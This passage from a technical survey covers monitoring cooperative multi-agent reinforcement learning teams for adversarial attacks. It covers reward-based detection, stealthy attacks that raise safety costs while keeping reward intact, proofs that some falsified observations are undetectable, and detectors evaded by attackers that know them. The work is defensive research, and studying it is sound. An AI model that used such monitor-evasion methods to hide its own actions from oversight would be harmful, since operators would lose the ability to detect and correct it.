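An attacker can also strike rarely. If the return falls by 10.6 in one episode out of twenty, the mean falls by only 0.53, and the formula gives about 740 episodes to detect the change. Counting low returns detects such attacks sooner than averaging does. If returns are normally distributed, only 1% of undisturbed episodes end below 10.7, compared with 63% of attacked ones, so a monitor that counted returns below 10.7 would need about 320 episodes for the same error rates. Random variation in returns can therefore delay the detection of small or occasional damage for a long time,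 although a collapse would still be visible.

### Rewards within an episode

Waiting for whole episodes may make a monitor too slow, but treating every step as a separate sample violates the formula's assumption that samples are uncorrelated, because rewards at neighbouring steps tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of steps in a thousand-step episode has a correlation of 0.1, the thousand rewards contain only as much information about the mean as about ten independent ones. A monitor that ignored the correlation would set its threshold far too close to the mean and raise constant false alarms.

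Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measured these correlations for a single trained agent controlling a simulated running robot. The correlations lasted for hundreds of steps, and the rewards varied more at some points in the episode than at others. Adding up the rewards discards this information. Suppose the rewards from the first and second halves of an episode are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers each half's reward by 1. The total falls by 2 but has a standard deviation of about 10, so by the formula a monitor of the total would need 329 episodes. A monitor that relied mainly on the less variable first half would need only 13.

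Their test does this for any pattern of correlations. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the rewards at the different steps, estimated from recorded episodes, the monitor tracks the weighted sum

$$\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} X$$

instead of the plain sum of the rewards $X$. This gives noisy steps little weight. Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test has a better chance of detecting an equal drop at every step if the rewards are normally distributed. Without that assumption, it is still at least as good as testing the plain mean when the record is long.

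In the experiments, tests based on this idea detected every increase in control cost, usually within a few episodes. On a pendulum-balancing task, a test of the plain mean missed even a tripling of that cost. The weighted test could miss a loss when some rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, as with a longer pendulum. Running several tests in parallel largely solved this. All of these disturbances were changes to the environment, and an attacker who knew the weights could try to confine the damage to the noisy steps.

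### Repeated tests

A monitor tests repeatedly, so even if each test has a false positive rate of only 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm after a hundred independent tests on a healthy team is 63%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which is about comparing robot policies, shows in simulation that a test designed for a fixed number of trials loses its guarantee on false positives if it is repeated as results come in.

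Greenberg and Mannor instead set the threshold for the whole period of monitoring. They draw complete episodes at random from the record, which preserves the correlations within each episode, then string them together and run all the planned tests on this artificial history. They repeat this many times and choose the threshold at which 5% of the histories trigger an alarm. On new undisturbed data, the false alarm rate was close to 5% per 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task, even with 10 to 40 tests per episode.

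Their agents were no longer learning. During training, the normal return keeps changing, as Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) found with a two-agent team in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. One agent sees the target's colour and sends a message, which the other must interpret to move to the right landmark. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, the researchers changed which landmark earned the reward. Each detector compared the ten latest values with earlier ones, and the researchers ran it three times.

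| Signal | Runs with detection | Average delay in episodes | Average alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw return | 1 of 3 | 18,424 | 0 |
| Average of the last 8 returns | 3 of 3 | 104 | 298 |
| Variability of that average | 3 of 3 | 251 | 11 |

The raw return did badly partly because, at the chosen settings, the test raised an alarm only when the ten latest returns were almost completely separate from the earlier ones. Smoothing made the test too easy to trigger. Neighbouring averages share seven of their eight returns, so they drift together, and this drift can trigger a false alarm. The third signal, which the paper proposes, was the most usable, but its delay varied widely between runs. An attack lasting a hundred episodes could easily have ended before the alarm.

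Other signals can change before the reward does. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, disturbed 21 single agents in 168 trials. Their monitor, which tracks how well observations and actions predict what happens next, detected 89.3% of the disturbances, while reward monitoring detected 44.0%. Its median delay was less than a quarter as long. The comparison somewhat favours their monitor, because it raised an alarm if any of four measures left its normal range. Reward monitoring used only one measure, so it had fewer chances to raise an alarm, true or false.

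### Late, rare and missing rewards

If a false reading makes a warehouse robot take a wrong turn, the team may not miss a delivery until many steps later, after the attacker has stopped. The loss can still show in the team's return, but too late to prevent it.

Each rare reward also carries little information. If an operator learns only whether a team won, and the win rate falls from 95% to 90%, the operator needs about 320 battles to detect the fall at the error rates used above. With a record of damage and kills, the operator could detect it sooner.

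A rare reward is still observable, since a period without points shows that no shelf has arrived. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes this case from one in which the reward is not observed at all. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out the rewards and then leaves. The task stays the same, but nobody records how well the agent is doing. In the extreme case, which *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls hopeless, the reward is never observable.

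These papers study agents that must learn without seeing every reward, but a monitor has the same difficulty. A simulator can calculate the reward from the full state, while a deployed team has only its sensors. Trained policies choose actions without the reward, so a team can keep working after reward measurement stops. An operator who wants to monitor the return must therefore keep measuring the reward after training ends.

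### Which agent caused the loss

A fall in a shared reward does not reveal who caused it, because every agent receives the same number. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) defines the team's total shortfall as

$$\Delta = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is how the agents actually behave and $\pi^*$ is the best joint policy. Agent $i$'s marginal share is the improvement the team would see if that agent alone behaved as well as possible and the others carried on as before:

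$$\Delta_i = \max_{\pi'_i} J(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - J(\pi).$$

The agents' shares of a loss need not add up to the team's total loss. Suppose two robots must push a door together to earn one point, and both stand idle. Neither could earn the point alone, so each share is zero although the team has lost a point. If either robot could open the door alone, each share would be one point, and the sum would be twice the loss.

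A large share of the blame does not prove that an agent is compromised, either. In the navigation attack, the teammate that got stuck between two landmarks was not attacked, but it would also get a share, since the team would have done better if that agent had moved on. The operator also cannot calculate the shares from a record of returns alone, because doing so requires estimating what the team would have earned under policies it did not use.

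### Attacks that leave the reward intact

The attacks described so far all lower the team's reward. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong study attacks that make a team unsafe without lowering its reward.

Their teams learn under safety constraints. Besides the shared reward, each agent $i$ has a safety cost, such as one point for every step in which a robot comes too close to an obstacle. Training looks for the joint policy that maximises the expected return $J_R(\pi)$ subject to

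$$J_C^i(\pi) \leq c^i \quad \text{for every agent } i,$$

where $J_C^i$ is the expected discounted sum of agent $i$'s costs and $c^i$ is the limit. The attacker falsifies the observations of some agents to raise the team's total cost. An attack counts as stealthy if the mean reward does not fall by more than a set tolerance, which was zero in the experiments.

Reward and cost can rise together because safety limits often prevent a team from earning more. A delivery robot could make more deliveries if it could speed past people. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, prove for a single agent that any policy with a higher reward than the best safe policy must break the constraint, because no safe policy can earn more than the best one. An attacker can therefore make such an agent unsafe by pushing it towards a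 higher reward, and a monitor that checks only for drops in reward will miss the attack.

In a team, the unaffected agents may counteract the attack. If one car at a junction accelerates because of a false reading, another can brake. Zhu and colleagues call this cooperative resistance. Write $Q_C(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the predicted future safety cost, $\mathbf{a}_M$ for the actions of the compromised agents and $\mathbf{a}_U$ for those of the unaffected ones. If the team is exactly at its safety limit and the compromised agents change their actions by a small amount $\mathbf{d}_M$ that raises the cost, the others can stay within the limit only by making a change $\mathbf{d}_U$ with

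$$\nabla_{\mathbf{a}_U} Q_C \cdot \mathbf{d}_U = -\nabla_{\mathbf{a}_M} Q_C \cdot \mathbf{d}_M.$$

The MinMax attack accounts for this resistance. One variant finds the actions of the compromised agents that lead to the highest predicted cost even after the other agents have made their best small correction. It then searches for false readings that induce those actions. A second variant uses the predicted reward in place of the cost. Both need access to the team's policies, the full state and the networks that predict reward or cost.

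The equation shows that a suitable correction exists if the unaffected agents can influence the cost. A trained team may still not make this correction, because its policies are fixed and its agents may not see the danger in time.

### How far the cost can rise

Zhu and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage. If the attacker falsifies the readings of $m$ agents by at most $\epsilon$ for one step, the expected cost rises by at most

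$$2 m^2 \epsilon L c \left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $L$ is the maximum rate at which an agent's action probabilities can change with its readings, $c$ limits one agent's influence on the cost, and $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step.

The limit grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, $m$, because two effects multiply. Falsifying $m$ agents' readings can change the probabilities of the team's joint actions by up to $mL\epsilon$, and changing $m$ agents' actions can alter the predicted cost by up to $m$ times one agent's influence. Compromising three agents instead of one therefore multiplies the limit by nine, while tripling the size of the perturbation only triples it. For an attack that lasts the whole episode, the limit also contains a term that grows with $m^3\epsilon^2$, because early disturbances lead the team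 into unfamiliar states.

This is a loose upper limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction in the brackets alone is 99. The measured damage grew much more slowly with the number of agents than the limit does. In the main test, six agents controlled two simulated robot hands that had to turn two objects. The cost counted the steps in which one finger moved beyond its permitted range. The table shows the results of the cost-based attack, with $\epsilon = 0.06$, on teams trained with four algorithms.

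| Training algorithm | Reward, no attack | Reward, 3 agents attacked | Cost, no attack | Cost, 1 agent attacked | Cost, 3 agents attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 537.6 | 66.1 | 106.5 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 626.6 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 634.9 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 552.4 | 26.9 | 35.3 | 46.8 |

Attacking three agents instead of one multiplied the added cost by between 1.6 and 3.2, whereas quadratic growth would have multiplied it by nine. Larger perturbations did not reliably do more harm. When two or three agents were attacked, the damage to the WCMASAC team was greatest at a perturbation size of around $\epsilon = 0.06$.

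Random noise did not raise the MAPPO-Lag team's cost, so the attack exploited something that noise does not. In the MACPO team, noise in three agents' readings raised the cost to 128.8, almost as much as the attack did, but lowered the reward to 497.4. The attack's main advantage over noise there was that it kept the reward up. Planning for resistance brought only a modest gain. With three MAPPO-Lag agents attacked, the cost was 21.4, compared with 18.6 for a simpler attack that only maximised predicted cost. In four of twelve such comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the gain included zero.

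### Monitoring the cost

A test for a fall in reward would have missed all the attacks in the table, however many episodes it used. The attacks are easy to detect in the cost. The MAPPO-Lag team normally has no violations, so a single one would be a warning. For the other three teams, the sample-size formula gives about 7 to 20 episodes to detect the attack on one agent, if the spread in the paper's results reflects the normal variation between episodes.

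Watching for unusually high rewards can also help. With three agents attacked, the reward-based variant raised the HASAC-Lag team's reward from 542.7 to 586.4. A test for changes in either direction could detect this increase in about 24 episodes. But the cost-based attack raised the same team's reward by only 9.7, which would take more than 200 episodes to detect.

Defenders therefore need to monitor safety costs separately from the reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted cost with the observed one, or raising an alarm when the cost increases while the reward stays normal. Neither method works if the cost is calculated from the readings that the attacker falsifies. A robot that misperceives a nearby obstacle as distant will record no violation when it drives too close to it, so the monitor needs a separate sensor to measure the distance.

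## When do random states and actions hide an attack?

As well as checking the reward, a monitor can keep a record $x$ of the observations and actions and compare its probability in normal operation, $P_0(x)$, with its probability under an attack, $P_1(x)$. Random states and actions can hide an attack only if $P_0$ and $P_1$ are similar.

### The best possible detector

Suppose a warehouse robot normally turns left at a certain junction on half of its visits, and an attack raises this to 80%. In ten independent visits, the robot turns left eight times. This record is

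$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.5}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right)^{2} \approx 6.9$$

times as probable under the attack as in normal operation. A likelihood-ratio test raises an alarm when the ratio $P_1(x)/P_0(x)$ exceeds a threshold. According to a classic theorem by Neyman and Pearson, no other test with the same false positive rate catches a larger share of attacks. The test requires $P_1$, which a real monitor rarely knows, so its performance is an upper limit for practical detectors.

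The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio when the attack is under way:

$$D(P_1 \| P_0) = \sum_x P_1(x) \ln \frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}.$$

At the junction, it is 0.19 per visit. For independent visits the divergences add up, so ten visits give 1.9.

The divergence limits every detector. A detector reduces the whole record to an alarm or no alarm, and such a reduction can never increase the divergence. If $p_0$ is the false positive rate and $p_1$ the share of attacks caught, then

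$$p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} \leq D(P_1 \| P_0).$$

To catch 90% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate, a monitor needs a divergence of at least 3.82, which takes 20 visits to the junction. If the divergence over the whole record is 0.02, the monitor can catch at most 3.6% of attacks at the same false positive rate. If the divergence is zero, $p_1$ equals $p_0$. The alarm then goes off equally often with and without an attack, so the test is no better than guessing.

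The same divergence explains how many episodes reward monitoring needs. If an attack lowers a normally distributed return by $d$ and leaves its standard deviation $s$ unchanged, the divergence per episode is $d^2/2s^2$, so the number of episodes needed grows with $s^2/d^2$.

### A falsification that no test can find

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, apply this theory to false observations. Their simplest example lasts one step. State 1 occurs with probability 1/3 and state 2 with probability 2/3, and the agent should pick the action that matches the state it sees. The returns in the paper correspond to a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, 1/2 for the right action in state 2 and nothing for a wrong action. Without an attack, the expected return is

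$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.$$

An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the return to 0, but the agent sees state 1 in two-thirds of the episodes instead of one-third. The divergence is $\frac{1}{3}\ln 2 = 0.231$ per episode (the paper gives about 0.11), so a monitor with the error rates above needs at least 17 episodes to detect the attack. The best test, which counts how often state 1 appears, needs 30.

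Now suppose the attacker falsifies the state in only some episodes, as follows.

| True state | State shown | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent sees state 1 in a third of the episodes and state 2 in the rest, exactly as before the attack. Its actions depend only on what it sees, so their frequencies don't change either. The divergence is therefore zero, and even a million episodes of observations and actions would contain no evidence of the attack. The expected return is $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$, so the attacker gives up only a sixth of the original return to stay perfectly hidden.

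Whether an attack can be detected depends on which data the monitor receives. If the monitor also received the true reward, it would record a reward of zero in two-thirds of the attacked episodes, which never happens in normal operation. Franzmeyer and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent works out its reward from its own observations and actions, so the reward can be falsified too.

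### Impossible observations

In a deterministic environment, a single false reading can expose an attack. If a robot moves exactly one cell per step, a reading that puts it three cells further on has probability zero in normal operation, and the likelihood ratio is infinite. Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with a cart that balances a pole. Under an ordinary observation attack, the cart appears to jump sideways, which is physically impossible.

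If the starting state, transitions, observations and policy are all deterministic, a perfectly hidden attack on the sensors is harmless. Only one sequence of observations is normal, so the attacker would have to show the agent exactly that sequence. The agent would then take its normal actions, and the system would go through its normal states. Zheng and colleagues are therefore right that randomness matters for detection.

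However, an attack can stay hidden even when the transitions are not random. In the environments that Franzmeyer and colleagues used, everything after the starting state follows fixed physics. A false history that begins in a plausible starting state and obeys the same physics contains no impossible step, even if the real pole has fallen over.

Randomness also does not guarantee that a harmful attack can stay hidden. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that some environments allow no perfectly hidden attack. In a small grid world with a random starting cell, they trained an attacker to lead an agent into lava without showing it any impossible movement. The attacker succeeded when the agent started from one cell but left it alone when it started from another, because no believable sequence of observations led from there to the lava.

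For an agent that normally sees the full state, they divide detection into three checks:

1. Is every observation a possible state?
2. Does each observation follow the previous observation and action with the normal probability?
3. Once those two are known, are older observations and actions irrelevant to what comes next?

If any answer is no, the agent is not in its normal environment. If all three are yes, its observations have the same distribution as in normal operation, but the true states may not. The agent also has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of steps, so it may miss attacks that a longer record would reveal.

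### Automated detectors and human observers

Franzmeyer and colleagues built a simple detector for the second check. They trained a small neural network on normal data to predict the next observation, and the detector raised an alarm if the actual observation was too far from the prediction. They set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 3% on normal data held out from training.

They tested the detector on an ordinary attack trained only to reduce the reward, on perfectly hidden attacks, and on a relaxed version that tolerates small departures from normal transitions. The table shows the results for an agent that has to balance a pendulum. The budget limits the perturbation after each observation is scaled by its maximum.

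| Attack | Budget | Flagged as attacked | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.2% | −189.4 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 96.2% | −797.2 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 97.7% | −1,387.0 |
| Relaxed hidden | 0.05 | 1.6% | −638.8 |
| Relaxed hidden | 0.2 | 4.9% | −1,170.1 |
| Perfectly hidden | 1 | 3.6% | −1,204.8 |

The perfectly hidden attack had the largest budget and caused 85% of the loss that the strongest ordinary attack did, yet the detector flagged it about as often as normal operation. Cutting the ordinary attack's budget to a quarter reduced its damage by almost half but barely affected detection. A small perturbation is therefore a poor guarantee of stealth, although stealth is the usual reason for limiting $\epsilon$.

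Concealment reduced the attack's damage more when averaged over all four test environments, including the pendulum. At a budget of 0.05, the ordinary attack achieved a normalised damage score of 85%, the relaxed attack 55% and the perfectly hidden attack 57%.

Theory shows that no detector with the same data could do better against the perfectly hidden attack. The relaxed attack is detectable in principle, and its detection rate may be low partly because the detector was simple. Its network had two hidden layers of ten units each, and it looked for single implausible transitions instead of adding up weak evidence over an episode.

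In a study that took about 15 minutes, ten graduate students watched videos of attacked and normal behaviour and judged which were which, without knowing the study's purpose beforehand. They could distinguish two kinds of ordinary attack from normal behaviour, but not the hidden attacks. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to recognise the hidden attacks.

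*CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents that learn from images, uses a version of this work as its detectability-aware baseline.

### Altered actions

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, study an attacker who sits between an agent's policy and its environment. The monitor sees the true states and the actions that the policy chose, but not the actions carried out. An altered action can therefore reveal itself only through the next state. The average evidence per step is the information rate

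$$I = \mathbb{E}\left[ D\big(T'(s, a, \cdot) \,\|\, T(s, a, \cdot)\big) \right],$$

where $T$ gives the normal probabilities of the next state, $T'$ gives those under attack, and the average covers the situations that arise during the attack.

The monitor does not know when an attack will begin. A standard method for this problem, called CUSUM, adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each new step to a running total. It resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. If the operator accepts one false alarm every $N$ steps on average, the shortest achievable worst-case average delay is about

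$$\frac{\ln N}{I}$$

for large $N$. CUSUM approaches this limit if the monitor knows $T'$. Halving the information rate doubles the delay, whereas making false alarms ten times rarer adds only $2.3/I$ steps.

Russo and Proutiere's first test concerns a store that holds up to 35 items. Each day the agent decides how many to order, and customers buy a random number, six on average. If the attacker removes one item from an order, the next day's stock looks as if customers had bought one more. With the paper's demand distribution, one missing item per day gives an information rate of about 0.086, as long as the store neither fills up nor runs out, and three missing items give 0.69. For an operator who accepts one false alarm per thousand days, the delay formula predicts detection after about 80 days with one missing item per day and about 10 days with three. If customers bought exactly six items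 every day, the operator could detect the first missing item the next day.

In the simulations, Russo and Proutiere compared an attack that could change each order by at most three items with one with a limited information rate. They chose limits at which both attacks did similar damage. The second attack took roughly three times as long to detect. They argue that a limit on the size of changes ignores how the system responds and what the monitor measures.

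Their second test uses a linear system, in which a controller keeps two numbers near zero while random noise disturbs them. In one dimension, a fixed push that moves the system by $u$ has an information rate of

$$I = \frac{u^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Twice as much noise thus quadruples the time needed to detect the same push.

In the two-dimensional example, attacks that affected the system more also had higher information rates. If the attacker valued damage too highly compared with stealth, the best attack made the system unstable, which a monitor would certainly notice. Randomised attacks gave the attacker a better trade-off between damage and stealth than predictable ones.

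When an attack alters actions, the monitor still sees the true states. Russo and Proutiere prove that the loss of return from such an attack is at most a constant times the largest change in the probabilities of the next state. An attack that leaves those probabilities unchanged is therefore perfectly hidden but harmless, whereas a false observation can be both perfectly hidden and harmful because the monitor does not see what really happens. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant is almost 20,000 times the maximum reward per step, so the theorem does not rule out serious damage from an altered-action attack that is only slightly detectable.

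The theorem assumes that the reward depends on the state and the action the policy chose. If the reward depends instead on the action carried out, and the monitor sees the reward, it provides extra evidence, and its divergence adds to that of the states. Russo and Proutiere note that attacks are easy to detect when such rewards are not random, since a single reward that does not match the chosen action reveals the change. This supports what Zheng and colleagues say about random rewards, but even a random reward can add to the evidence from the states but cannot reduce it.

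### What a team adds

Both papers study single agents. The limits from KL divergence also apply to teams, but a team has several partial records instead of one complete record, and its normal behaviour is harder to define.

When agents have only partial views, an attack can leave no evidence in one agent's record but plenty in the team's. Suppose two robots look at the same aisle, which is blocked half the time, and their cameras normally disagree in 5% of cases. An attacker replaces the first robot's readings with coin tosses. That robot still sees a blocked aisle half the time, so its own readings have a divergence of zero. But the two robots now disagree in half the cases, which gives their joint record a divergence of 0.83 per look. A monitor with both sets of readings could detect the attack after as few as five looks. Comparing the readings requires a channel between the robots that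 the attacker does not control.

A partial view also complicates the third check above, because each observation then depends on older ones even in normal operation. A monitor that treated this dependence as evidence of an attack would constantly raise false alarms, so it must learn how each observation depends on the whole history, which takes much more data.

A teammate trying to detect altered actions may rarely have the compromised robot in view. If it gets useful evidence in only one step out of ten, its information rate falls to a tenth and detection takes ten times as long.

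When agents respond to their teammates, unusual behaviour can have an innocent cause. A robot that suddenly turns left on 80% of its visits may be under attack, or it may be driving around a teammate that has broken down in the right-hand aisle. Both cases can produce the same record, and a monitor could tell them apart only if it also knew about the breakdown. $P_0$ therefore has to describe how a healthy robot behaves given what its teammates are doing. Teammates can also compensate for a compromised agent, so that the evidence of the attack shows up in the teammates' behaviour instead of the team's results. While the agents are still learning, $P_0$ also keeps changing, as the normal return does.

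Exploration during training makes an attack even harder to detect. Suppose an agent has five actions and chooses at random in 10% of steps, so each non-preferred action has a probability of 2%. An attacker who forces one of these actions in 5% of steps raises its probability to 6.9%. The divergence is 0.038 per step, so a monitor needs at least about 100 steps to reach the error rates above. After training, when the agent always takes its preferred action, a monitor that knew the agent's policy and observations and saw the executed action would detect the attack at the first forced action.

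### How detection becomes possible again

A second sensor can expose an attack that is perfectly hidden in the first sensor's readings. Suppose the monitor in the one-step example also has a sensor that the attacker cannot change and that makes independent errors. The hidden attack does not change how often the first sensor gives each reading, but it changes how often the two sensors agree. The table shows the minimum number of episodes needed for a 90% chance of detection with a 1% false positive rate.

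| Accuracy of the second sensor | Divergence per episode | Minimum episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | No number is enough |
| 60% | 0.041 | 95 |
| 75% | 0.279 | 14 |
| 90% | 0.926 | 5 |

Even the sensor with 60% accuracy makes perfect concealment impossible, because the attacker could keep the joint frequencies normal only by showing the true state every time.

Franzmeyer and colleagues call such protected observations reality feedback. In one of their grid worlds, the attacker could move the landmarks that an agent used for navigation but not the walls. The agent could have noticed the attack by comparing the distances between the landmarks and the walls. The choice of what to protect also matters. In the cart task, they protected the reading of either the cart or the pole and trained the agent against attacks. The agent performed better when the pole reading was protected,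 but the experiment did not measure whether it detected the attack.

Authentication can prevent an attacker from changing readings between a sensor and the policy. The sensor attaches a cryptographic code to each reading, and the receiver checks that the code matches. This does not help if the attacker fools the sensor itself, for example with a patch in front of a camera. An attacker could also replay recorded readings, which would still carry valid codes, so the code must also cover the time of measurement. Franzmeyer and colleagues mention attackers who fed recorded normal data to surveillance cameras and to an industrial control panel.

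If the divergence is small but not zero, a longer record can be enough to detect the attack, provided that the attack continues. Damage accumulates in the meantime, so a weak attack can do more harm before it is detected than a strong one. In the store example, when three items go missing per day, about 30 are lost before the alarm at day 10, but when one goes missing per day, about 80 are lost before the alarm at day 80.

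## Can teammates detect a compromised agent?

An attacker who can falsify everything a robot senses may still be unable to hide what the robot does, because its teammates have their own sensors and can see it drive past a shelf it should have fetched. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) presents a detector based on this idea. Each agent watches the others, without needing a central monitor or access to their sensor readings.

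### Predicting a teammate's next action

The detector works in four steps:

1. When the team has finished learning, its policies stay fixed and it plays 20,000 normal episodes.
2. From these episodes, agent $i$ trains a recurrent neural network to predict agent $j$'s next action. The network sees only agent $i$'s own history and gives a probability $p(a)$ for every action $a$ open to agent $j$.
3. In operation, agent $i$ gives each action $a_j$ that agent $j$ takes a score,

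$$z = \ln \frac{p(a_j)}{\max_a p(a)}.$$

4. Agent $i$ averages the scores over the last $w$ steps, or over the whole episode so far, and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold.

Suppose a robot predicts that its teammate will drive forward with probability 0.7, turn left with probability 0.2 and turn right with probability 0.1. Driving forward scores 0, turning left −1.25 and turning right −1.95. If the predictions were 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, either turn would score −0.03, so the teammate could take any action while barely lowering its average score.

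Dividing by the highest probability stops the watcher's uncertainty from counting against the agent it watches. With plain log probabilities, every action in the near-uniform case would score about −1.1, far below the −0.36 for driving forward in the other case.

A healthy teammate does not always take the likeliest action. If it chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its score averages −0.45, while a teammate that chooses uniformly at random averages −1.07. A teammate that always takes the likeliest action, such as driving forward, averages 0. That is also abnormal, but a test that flags only low scores will miss it.

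An agent monitoring a teammate must observe the teammate's actions or infer them from its movements. It can detect odd actions caused by false readings or altered commands, but it cannot tell what caused them.

### Results against ordinary attacks

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector with one compromised agent in four scenarios: two SMAC battles, a predator-prey game called Tag, and a grid game in which agents forage for food. They used the observation attack that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2020 and an action attack trained to minimise the team's reward. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked episode as more abnormal than a random normal one.

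| Scenario | Agents in the team | Action attack | Observation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 2s3z | 5 | 1 | 0.999 |
| SMAC, MMM | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 3 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging | 5 | 0.979 | 0.873 |

These attacks were therefore not hard to detect, even though the watchers had only partial views. Detection was also fast in the ten-unit battle, which can last 150 steps. The average delay was under 10 steps at a false positive rate close to zero, and around 20 or less when the attack started at a random moment in the first half. Kazari and colleagues counted each missed attack as detected at the end of the episode, so a low average also means that the detector missed few attacks.

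Detection took a larger share of the episode in Tag, where episodes last 25 steps, than in SMAC. A SMAC unit has more than ten possible actions, including some that a healthy unit would almost never take, and an attacker is likely to choose one of these rare actions. Agents in Tag have only five actions, and in the first few steps all five look almost equally likely to the teammates watching them.

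Even detection within ten steps may be too slow, because the Wolfpack attack alters actions for only four steps and could end before the average has fallen far enough.

Short averaging windows also delayed detection in the ten-unit battle when the false positive rate was held at 1%. An average over a few steps varies widely even in normal operation, so the operator has to set the threshold very low to avoid false alarms.

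Long windows, by contrast, delay detection when an attack starts late. Suppose normal steps score −0.2, attacked steps score −2 and the alarm is triggered when the average falls below −0.5. If an attack begins after 50 normal steps, an average over the whole episode triggers the alarm after 11 attacked steps, while an average over the last ten steps triggers it after 2. An attack from the first step triggers the alarm immediately in either case.

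### Attackers who know the detector

The attacks in the table were not designed to avoid detection. Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers with access to the predictions and thresholds. In the SMAC battles and Tag, these attackers could lower their detection rate only by behaving more like the healthy agent, which reduced the damage they did.

The foraging game was an exception, because an attacker there did as much damage as the unconcealed action attack but was caught only about 20% of the time. The detector's AUC against the unconcealed attack in that game was 0.979, so a high AUC against ordinary attacks does not show that a detector will stop an attacker who knows about it.

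Kazari and colleagues give two possible explanations. The agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to predict what another will do, or the task may require such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour causes a large loss. The second explanation fits the experiments of Andam and colleagues, where returns fell fastest in foraging tasks that required every agent to act at the same time.

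The remedy depends on which explanation is correct, which the experiment does not show. If the watching teammates see too little, pooling their observations could help. If a harmful change in behaviour is small, the KL divergence between normal and attacked behaviour may also be small, and then no detector that relies on that behaviour can do well.

### Continuous actions

The detector needs a probability for every action, but a robot joint that accepts any torque allows infinitely many actions. Dividing each torque into three levels does not scale, because an action with nine dimensions would have 19,683 combinations. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) instead predict a Gaussian distribution for the teammate's action, which for nine dimensions takes nine means and 45 variances and covariances, or 54 numbers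 in total.

The score is again the logarithm of the action's probability density divided by the highest density. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this is

$$z = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu),$$

or minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how many standard deviations the action lies from the prediction, allowing for correlations. For example, if two joints normally move together, a movement of only one of them counts as a large deviation.

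If the Gaussian prediction is correct, the normal score has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$ in every situation, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In the discrete version, the normal average depends on the situation: it is −0.45 for predictions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but −0.09 for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. With a constant mean, the watcher can apply CUSUM to the deviations from it:

$$c_t = \max\left(0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{-d/2 - z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}} - w\right).$$

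Here $w$ is an allowance for normal variation, not a window length. A second sum, with the sign of the fraction reversed, detects scores that are too high. The watcher raises an alarm when either sum passes its threshold.

With $d = 4$ and $w = 0.5$, an action two standard deviations from the prediction in each of four uncorrelated dimensions scores −8 and adds 3.7 to the first sum. An action that matches the prediction exactly scores 0 and adds 0.9 to the second. Healthy agents vary more than this, so an agent that matched the prediction at every step would eventually trigger an alarm too.

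The tests covered four environments. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. In Pistonball, ten pistons push a ball. In Tag and World Comm, a team chases one opponent. The table gives the AUC for each attack and, in brackets, its damage as a percentage of the damage from the reward-minimising attack.

| Environment | Reward-minimising | Random actions | Small gradient-based changes | Attacker trained to evade |
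|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 0.996 (100%) | 0.995 (66%) | 0.674 (32%) | 0.929 (89%) |
| Tag | 0.993 (100%) | 0.843 (91%) | 0.653 (31%) | 0.988 (99%) |
| World Comm | 0.995 (100%) | 0.677 (66%) | 0.884 (27%) | 0.992 (90%) |
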